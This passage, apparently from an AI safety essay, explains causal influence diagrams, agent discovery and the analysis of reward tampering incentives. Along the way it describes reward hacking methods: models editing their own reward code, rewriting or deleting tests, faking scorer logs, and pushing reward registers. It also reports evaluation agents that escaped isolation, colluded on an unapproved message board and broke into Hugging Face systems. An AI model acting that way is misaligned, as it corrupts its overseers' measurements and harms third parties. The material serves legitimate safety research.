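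The definition of an instrumental control incentive requires only that the expected difference in utility is not zero, so it does not help shorten the list. A difference of 0.000001 counts as much as a difference of 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives.

In practice, engineers leave out an arrow when they consider the influence too small to matter. The finished diagram doesn't record this judgement about size, which can also be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, an influence that adds only 0.001 to the reward at each step adds 1 over a thousand steps. Engineers can also miss an influence entirely, as the developers of the evolved circuit did when it picked up signals from nearby computers.

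### Choosing a level of detail

A diagram with fewer variables avoids the excess of arrows, but choosing those variables also involves assumptions. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the state of a robot vacuum's environment may consist of the positions of dirt and obstacles. For an agent that interacts with the wider world, they suggest the state of the entire universe as physicists conceive of it.

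An engineer who lists only dirt and obstacles assumes that the robot cannot affect its reward through anything else, and that situations with the same description have the same effects. Suppose a diagram has one node for the room, with the values "clean" and "dirty". It cannot represent a robot that sweeps dirt under a rug, which makes the room look clean but leaves it dirty. The engineer would need separate nodes for the visible floor and the space under the rug.

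How much detail a diagram needs depends partly on what the agent can do. The single node is enough for a robot that cannot lift a rug, because dirt would be visible wherever the robot put it. If engineers give the robot a better arm or a better learning algorithm, the same diagram may fail even though the room has not changed. Treating the whole universe as one state omits nothing, but it puts the reward program in the same node as the task, so the diagram no longer separates tampering with the program from doing the task.

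### Arrows that appear during a run

Everitt and colleagues also concede in *Agent Incentives* that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in a causal diagram. Suppose the robot cannot reach the light switch until it has pushed a stool against the wall. An engineer could draw an arrow from the robot's actions to the switch from the beginning. This is correct, since some sequence of actions reaches the switch, but it does not show that removing the stool would solve the problem.

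Alternatively, the engineer could give each variable a separate node for every time step and add the position of the stool:

first action → position of stool → light at the next step.

The second action would also have an arrow to the light. The function that computes the light would let that action work only if the stool was in place. This represents the change accurately, but only because the engineer thought of the stool.

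The model of a modifiable reward function uses the same device by representing the function's parameters as nodes. It assumes a fixed rule for how those parameters change. If the agent could alter that rule, for instance by locking its owner out of the reward code, the rule would need a node too. One could then ask whether the agent can alter whatever determines that node, so at some point the engineer has to treat something as fixed.

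### Influences that designers believe they have excluded

Everitt and colleagues partly answer the objection that designers rarely know the true causal structure. Many of the relevant relationships follow from choices about the agent and its objective. For example, the engineers who wrote the formula for a recommender's predicted clicks know which inputs it uses, because they chose them.

This answer is convincing for arrows into a formula that the engineers wrote. It is weaker when the design choice is to keep an agent away from something. Engineers can decide that an agent will have no access to outside systems, but the software and hardware may not enforce that decision.

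An incident in July 2026 shows that a diagram of the actual environment can be wrong. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to research METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

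A diagram that took the isolation for granted would have had no arrow from an agent's actions to other agents or to outside systems. On METR's account of the motive, the actual diagram contained a path like this:

action → outside systems → information about the scorer → later action → score.

The path leads to the score only through the agent's own later actions. Under the reward tampering paper's rule for observations, an agent's only reason to influence such systems would be to gain information, which agrees with METR's judgement. Protecting the scorer's code would not have closed this path, because an agent can use it without changing the scorer.

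Comparing the diagrams would have revealed the path if someone had drawn the arrow to outside systems as a precaution. But an engineer who believes that a barrier works has no obvious reason to draw an arrow through it, and would leave the arrow out of both diagrams. The incident gives designers a reason to test whether a system is isolated, even when they built the barrier themselves, though one incident doesn't show how often such barriers fail.

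Reconstructing the true diagram afterwards can also be difficult. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on such records has to consider what could have influenced them, so the records belong in the diagram too.

### Testing a diagram by experiment

Experiments are a more general way to get the diagram right than relying on knowledge of the design. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how to work out a causal influence diagram by intervening on a system, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

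"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

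Kenton and colleagues express this idea in a graph by giving each ordinary variable $V$ a mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which determines how $V$ depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Arrows between mechanisms show, for example, that a change in the environment leads the agent to adopt a different rule.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the intended square with probability $p=0.75$ and slips to the opposite one otherwise. Its new position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and the mouse gets a utility $U$ of 1 if it finds the cheese. The expected utility of going right is

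$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7,$$

and that of going left is 0.3. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, expressed by $p$, and $\tilde U$ is the distribution of the cheese, expressed by $q$. Changing either can reverse the best choice.

| Change | $p$ | $q$ | Utility of going right | Utility of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Move the cheese | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
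| Make the ice more slippery | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that learns of these changes will start going left. The graph therefore has arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to the decision rule $\tilde D$. The experimenter has to keep each change in place over many rounds so that the mouse can adapt. If the cheese moves only once and without warning, the mouse will go right as usual, and the experimenter will learn nothing about its reasons.

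The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it would stop responding if it were equally likely to find cheese wherever it stood. By contrast, the arrow from $\tilde U$ does not depend on any further effect of the cheese, and it disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues call this second kind of arrow terminal, and use it to identify what an agent values for its own sake.

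Three algorithms use these ideas.

1. **Finding the arrows.** The algorithm takes two variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other changes. After doing this for all pairs of ordinary and mechanism variables, it repeats some of the tests with downstream effects cut off, to find the terminal arrows.
2. **Finding the agents.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.
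3. **Translating back.** The last algorithm starts from a causal influence diagram and derives the arrows between mechanisms. An engineer who already has a diagram can therefore work out which changes the agent should respond to, and check whether it does.

The first algorithm would distinguish the two programs for the taped camera by holding the tape fixed and varying the picture. It would also show whether the stop button controls the lamp. Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are demanding. Agents must always choose optimally after each change, and experimenters must be able to make every variable any deterministic function of its parents.

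### A missing agent and a hidden dependence

The method resolves one confusion about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. A component called the critic estimates the reward of each possible action, and another called the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The action influences the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's objective is to make its estimates match the actual rewards.

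Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had questioned whether causal influence diagrams were reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its objective. The graphical criterion therefore implies that the system has no incentive to influence either, although it is designed to influence both.

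The experiments show that the actor is an agent too. Its objective is to follow the critic's advice, and its decision rule changes if that objective changes. The correct diagram therefore has two agents, so the criterion for single-agent diagrams does not apply. If an engineer instead merges the actor and critic into one agent, the diagram admits instrumental control incentives on the state and the reward, as expected.

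The method also shows a dependence that an ordinary diagram cannot. Engineers train the redesigned recommender's predictor on past clicks. The graph of mechanisms therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from there to the recommender's decision rule. This means the recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, even though its influence diagram admits no incentive to change their opinions.

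Kenton and colleagues write that this example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", including their own group's earlier work. They conclude that one can trust the analysis only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. So an engineer who has drawn every ordinary arrow correctly must still check how each function in the model came about.

### What the experimenter has to supply

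The algorithms find arrows only among the variables they are given. An experimenter who has never thought of the light switch will not include it in the list or vary it in an experiment.

The choice of variables also affects which ones count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues give an example whose variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the diagram keeps the blueprint but omits the correctness of the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but a designer looking for tampering could get different answers from them.

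Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised a related objection in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022). Experimenters must first divide the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but in a physical system it may be unclear what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex does, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the method relies on a division, but replied that in a repeated game it follows naturally from the ordinary variables. He also said that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, whether or not it led to practical algorithms.

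Experiments can also require a lot of work. For ten variables with two values each, there are 90 ordered pairs, and the basic procedure may have to try all 256 settings of the other eight variables for each pair. Skipping settings risks missing an influence that appears in only one of them, as when the robot can reach the switch only with the stool in place. For a trained system, each change to a mechanism may also require retraining, since most trained policies stop adapting when training ends. To find out whether an agent can get past a barrier, the experimenters have to let it try, so they need further safeguards in case it succeeds.

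Although designers cannot list variables they have never thought of, they can allow for the possibility that such variables exist. Halpern and colleagues model a person who knows that their causal beliefs may be incomplete. The person estimates the probability $\xi$ that an action will produce a result they cannot explain, and the value $v^*$ of learning from such a surprise. The action is then worth

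$$\xi v^* + (1-\xi)\times(\text{its expected value if there is no surprise}).$$

Suppose a routine test of the cleaning robot is worth 5 and has no chance of a surprise. Leaving the robot alone in a furnished room for a week is worth only 2 if nothing unexpected happens, but the designer sees a 10% chance of a surprise worth 50. The week's expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, so the designer should choose it over the routine test. If the routine test were worth 8, the designer would run that instead and might never find out about the light switch. The designer has to guess both $\xi$ and $v^*$ without knowing what the surprise would be.

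## From a path in the diagram to the behaviour of a trained system

Whether the trained cleaning robot will tape its lens, switch off the light or tidy the room depends on the size of each effect, what happened during training and what the robot has learned about its surroundings. The engineers cannot predict which it will do from the diagram alone, even if they have drawn the environment correctly, including the lens and the light switch.

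### What a path leaves undecided

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so in the reward tampering paper Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to rule out instrumental goals, never to establish that a system has them.

The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and this can be hard to measure. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, attributes this difficulty to the nested counterfactual in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The counterfactual compares two actions that cannot both occur in a single run, so experiments cannot always determine the incentive's strength without further assumptions.

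The definition can also miss an incentive when optimal policies tie, because it requires a difference under every optimal policy. Suppose taping the lens carries the same 0.2 penalty as tidying. Each action then brings 0.8, so both are optimal. A robot that tapes would lose its reward if the lens stayed clear, but a robot that tidies gets 0.8 whatever happens to the lens. Because the tidying policy shows no difference, under the definition there is no incentive to control the lens, even though training could produce the robot that tapes.

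Trained systems are often worse than optimal, which can make tampering more attractive. With a penalty of 0.3 for taping, a competent robot tidies, because tidying earns it 0.8 and taping earns it 0.7. But a robot that succeeds at tidying only half the time averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when it tries, so it does better with the tape until it improves.

The theorem that links paths to incentives covers a single decision. Carey shows that when there are several, whether an incentive exists at one step depends on the policy at the other steps. His example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an incentive to control the second, but if it has set the first to 8, the second makes no difference.

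Carey defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive. The incentive may hold for all optimal policies at the other steps, for at least one optimal policy, for all policies, or for at least one policy. The last version is the weakest, since each of the others implies it. To test for it, one treats every other decision as a chance node and applies the single-decision criterion. If the graph has no suitable path, none of the four versions is present. The criterion can therefore rule out incentives in a task with several decisions, but a path is even weaker evidence that an incentive is present than it is for one decision.

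For example, if the robot needs a stool to reach the light switch, the second action can have an incentive to control the light only if the policy moves the stool.

Other agents can undermine even the negative result. Carey notes that if another agent can observe the robot's policy and respond to it, the policies may influence each other through paths missing from the original causal graph. Suppose an inspector reads the robot's code and disconnects any robot that would tape its lens. The code then affects the reward before the robot has done anything, and a diagram with arrows only from actions would omit this effect.

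The choice of which part of a program to draw as the agent caused trouble with the actor-critic system, and it also matters for a Q-learner. In an example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano, a diagram that treats the whole program as the agent admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the diagram instead treats only the component that chooses the action as the agent, with the estimated reward as its utility, the next state is no longer on the path from the action to the utility.

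Both diagrams describe the same program, with the same effects on the world. Carey's concept of an impact incentive covers the effect that the second diagram treats as a side effect. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy shifts it by more than a chosen amount from where a baseline policy would leave it. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from the variable to the utility. An engineer who cares about harm of any kind should check both criteria.

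### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

Incentive analysis describes policies that maximise expected reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will generally not produce agents that aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

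Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the computations that led to the action more likely to recur in similar situations. Those computations concern rubbish, bins and how to move an arm, so the robot becomes better at putting rubbish away, but the process need not create any computation about the button.

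The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason why it should then press the button, because training has never reinforced decisions aimed at pressing it. A capable robot whose goal is to clear up rubbish would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

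Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real system can survive. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

One reply is that training selects for policies with high reward, regardless of how they work internally. If taping the lens brings more reward than tidying, training favours a policy that tapes. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also refers only to policies and their expected utility. Everitt and colleagues likewise limit the reward tampering paper to what others call outer alignment, which concerns the objective that training rewards. They do not analyse whether the trained system pursues that objective, which is known as inner alignment.

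Turner finds the argument from selection too weak. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally aim at it. Selection for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the agent tampers during training. A small calculation with the cleaning robot shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot tapes its lens, which brings 1, and $1-p$ the probability that it tidies, which brings 0.8. Its expected reward is

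$$J = 0.8(1-p) + p = 0.8 + 0.2p.$$

Policy-gradient algorithms, a family that includes PPO, adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the probability through the usual formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected push towards taping is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

| Probability of taping, $p$ | Advantage of taping in reward | Expected push towards taping |
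|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | about 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | about 0.0000002 |

The diagram and the advantage of taping are the same in every row. But a robot that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of taping has only about a 1% chance of doing it once or more in 10,000 attempts. If it never tapes, the sampled rewards contain no information about taping, and training may end with a robot that tidies. This supports Turner's claim that an incentive that exists in theory need not become a motive. However, the push towards taping is never negative, so a long training run or a lucky accident can start a self-reinforcing process.

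Turner accepts the second half of this. When asked what happens if an AI presses the reward button early in training, he advises keeping the button out of its reach until the AI can model the effects of pressing it.

The earlier experiments with the rocks-and-diamonds grid and MONA fit this account, since ordinary training found the tampering strategy in both. The MONA experiment used PPO, which Turner names in a 2023 note that limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

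Neither result shows that the agents were pursuing reward. The agent that blocked the camera may have learned to get as many boxes as possible into the hole, which always brought reward in training. Turner's definition suggests testing this by letting the agent choose between a box that falls into the hole without a reward and a reward that comes without a box. For a designer who wanted exactly one box in the hole, the damage is the same whether the agent pursues boxes or reward. The difference matters when the agent meets a new opportunity, such as a panel that sets the reward directly, because an agent that pursues boxes may ignore the panel.

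The effect of a path also depends on when the agent learns. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from the process by which it chooses actions. Both run at once in a continual learner, but only the second continues in an agent whose training has ended. For an agent with a training cut-off, the diagram of the training environment shows what behaviour the reward could have reinforced. A path that opens only after deployment brings no further reinforcement, although the agent may still take it because of something it learned earlier. A continual learner can be shaped by the new path as soon as it tries it. The reward tampering paper models continual learners, and Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that train first and act later.

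Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead study how training builds an agent's habits of thought. He is tentative about some of this. He expects capable agents to have secondary, weaker desires for reward, and he thinks a broad range of training tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward because reward is what the tasks have in common. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model may begin with a much higher $p$ than a robot that moves at random, since its pretraining data can include descriptions of test suites and ways to cheat them.

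He still thinks reasoning about selection is useful for generating possible failures, whose plausibility one can then check against the details of training. A path in a causal influence diagram works well for suggesting such failures.

### What the agent has to know

An incentive exists in the environment whether or not the agent is aware of it. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives from intent, which he assesses in a model of the agent's beliefs. One of his two definitions of intent is close to the instrumental control incentive. Under this definition, an agent that chooses one policy over a worse one intends to influence a variable if the chosen policy would do no better than the worse one after losing control of that variable.

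If a robot tapes over its lens because it believes it would get no reward with the lens clear, it intends to influence the lens. A robot that does so out of habit, without believing that the lens affects the picture, has the same incentive but not the intent.

A result by Richens and Everitt (2024) bears on how much a capable agent should be expected to know about such paths. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they prove that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure performance by regret, the agent's shortfall in expected utility.

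The idea of the proof is to infer beliefs from the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an agent can bet that a room is dirty. It gains 1 if the room is dirty, loses 1 if the room is clean and gets 0 if it does not bet. Let $q$ be the probability that the room is dirty when nobody interferes. The experimenter announces that they will make the room dirty with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave it alone. The room is then dirty with probability $\lambda + (1-\lambda)q$, and an optimal agent starts to bet when this passes one half. If it starts at $\lambda = 0.375$, then

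$$q = \frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375} = 0.2.$$

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the window forced open, and the agent starts to bet at $\lambda = 1/6$. The same formula gives $q = 0.4$. The agent's bets thus reveal that opening the window doubles the chance of dirt. Richens and Everitt extend this method to every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent cannot see.

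For an optimal agent, the procedure recovers the causal graph and its probabilities exactly. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every change, the procedure may miss weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The theorems hold only under demanding conditions.

- The agent must do well under every local intervention on the environment's variables and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that refers to no other variable, such as fixing it or reversing it.
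- The agent knows which change has occurred, and must adapt without retraining.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The theorems also hold only for almost all environments, because finely tuned exceptions exist. One is a variable that changes the spread of the utility and leaves its average alone.
- The decision must not influence the utility by way of the environment. The bet satisfies this, since betting does not make the room dirty.

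The last condition excludes Markov decision processes, and therefore every tampering path of the form action → lens → picture → reward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. But the theorem as stated does not show that a robust agent knows how to tamper.

A later theorem does cover actions that change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. It must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

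$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of these choices narrows down the probability.

If $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound is about 0.006, which is six times the transition's probability. An agent could therefore be flawless at long tasks without having learned about a rare fault that would let it corrupt its reward.

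The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed by the agent, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. These assumptions may not hold where tampering is possible. When a designer relies on a camera, the environment is seldom fully observed, and an agent that locks its owner out of the reward code may be unable to return to an earlier state. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned a world model.

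The method was tested on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer sequences of sub-goals, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Each figure was an average over 10 experiments with retrained agents.

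Such a model could help a designer draw the actual diagram, since a capable agent may have learned influences that the designer missed. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from agents to improve safety. But transition probabilities alone generally do not determine which of two variables at the same time step causes the other, so the designer would still have to work out some of the arrows. The theorem also shows only that a policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

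Carey also cautions about relying on the 2024 theorem. Real systems do not adapt to all possible changes, so they need not have complete causal models. Their causal knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where engineers cannot easily read or alter it. And a model that predicts the effects of interventions cannot necessarily be used to evaluate the nested counterfactuals that define incentives. He suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models and looking for ways to extract them.

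### Rewards that an agent can push around

Most test environments deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot affect, so they contain no path for reward function tampering. *REALab* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, describes a platform that puts this channel inside the simulated world. *REALab* builds on the 2017 corrupt-reward model.

In REALab, the designer's program writes each reward to a register made of two blocks, and the distance between the blocks encodes the number. The agent can push or throw the blocks, or knock them with another object. Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback only at the next time step, while moving the base block corrupts all later feedback (Uesato et al., *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that pushes the base block once, at step 10, therefore affects 90 rewards.

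The omitted path in such a task is

action → position of block → number in register → reward.

Kumar and colleagues regard REALab as a unit test, a minimum standard that a safe training method should pass. They argue that tampering is no harder to avoid there than in the real world, so a method that fails the test should worry its designers. Passing is weaker evidence, because the blocks allow fewer ways to tamper than reality does. They are also less involved in the task than a human supervisor would be, so an agent is less likely to disturb them while doing it.

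Designers can also use the platform to test defences, such as placing the register out of reach or comparing several registers. Kumar and colleagues considered adding meters that detect tampering, but noted that this would amount to assuming that human supervisors can always detect tampering if they try hard enough.

Uesato and colleagues used REALab to study decoupled approval. An invented example shows why this method can remove the advantage of tampering. An agent can either tidy up or push a block. The supervisor's honest approval is 1 for tidying and 0 for pushing, but pushing adds 5 to whatever approval the register reports. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. With decoupled approval, it draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other.

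| Action under judgement | Honest approval | Average feedback if the agent takes that action | Average feedback if the agent takes a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Push the block | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

Pushing looks better by 4 with ordinary feedback, but tidying looks better by 1 with decoupled feedback, which matches the supervisor's honest margin. The numbers in the register are still false, but the error is now the same for both answers.

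In general, let $q(b)$ be the honest approval of action $b$ and $c(a)$ the corruption that action $a$ causes. The average feedback about $b$ is

$$q(b) + \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a).$$

The second term is the same for every $b$, so it cannot change their ranking. The agent can still push the block, but training does not reinforce the push.

This reasoning requires the agent to treat the feedback as an evaluation of only the action being asked about. An agent that maximised the sum of all future feedback would gain from one push of the base block. The reasoning also requires that the corruption not depend on which action the question is about. If the agent could make the register add 5 only when someone asks about pushing, the extra term would depend on $b$ and the agent would again prefer to push. A manipulated human supervisor might well respond this selectively.

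### Sorting cases that involve language models

The omitted path can also exist in ordinary software, when an engineer gives a language model files to edit and commands to run on the same computer that stores the tests or the scoring program. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), reported that language models sometimes edited their own reward code. This is direct reward function tampering, because the model changes the program that computes the reward. It also shows that the behaviour is not limited to agents trained from scratch in a tiny grid.

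Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a suite of tests. The model could earn the reward in several ways without writing a correct program.

| What the model does | Most natural classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the tests so that a faulty program passes | Reward function tampering | If the reward function is a fixed scorer that reads the test files as input, this is observation corruption |
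| Writes a program that gives the right answers only for the tested inputs | Gaming | The tests and the scorer are untouched, so the classification is fairly secure |
| Adds a false line to the log from which the scorer reads the results | Observation corruption | If the log stores the reward itself, this is reward function tampering |
| Deletes a difficult test while maintaining the suite | Reward function tampering | If the engineer allowed the model to remove tests, this may be gaming |

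The first row depends on where we draw the line between the reward function and its input, and the log in the third row raises a similar question. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues group interference with the reward program's output together with interference with its source code. On that reading, a REALab agent that pushes the blocks is tampering with its reward function, even though the program stays intact.

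The last row depends on what the engineer assumed. An engineer who asks a model to maintain the tests has deliberately drawn an arrow from the model's actions to the reward function. Deleting a test then violates the designer's conditions only if those conditions distinguish obsolete tests from inconvenient ones.

The classification matters because each kind of behaviour calls for a different precaution. Making the test files read-only would stop the model from rewriting them, but not from writing a program that recognises the tested inputs. Tests that the model has not seen would expose such a program, but would not help if the model could still write a false result to the log. The engineer could prevent that by having a separate machine run the tests and record the outcome.

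Among the earlier cases, Camera Dropbox is mostly observation corruption and CoastRunners is the clearest example of gaming. The NetHack agent that waited for a hallucinated Oracle could be either, depending on what its designers knew.

The Hugging Face incident fits none of these headings well, because learning how a scorer works does not by itself change the scorer or its inputs. That knowledge could lead to any of the three, or to better answers. Only the agents' later actions would show which.
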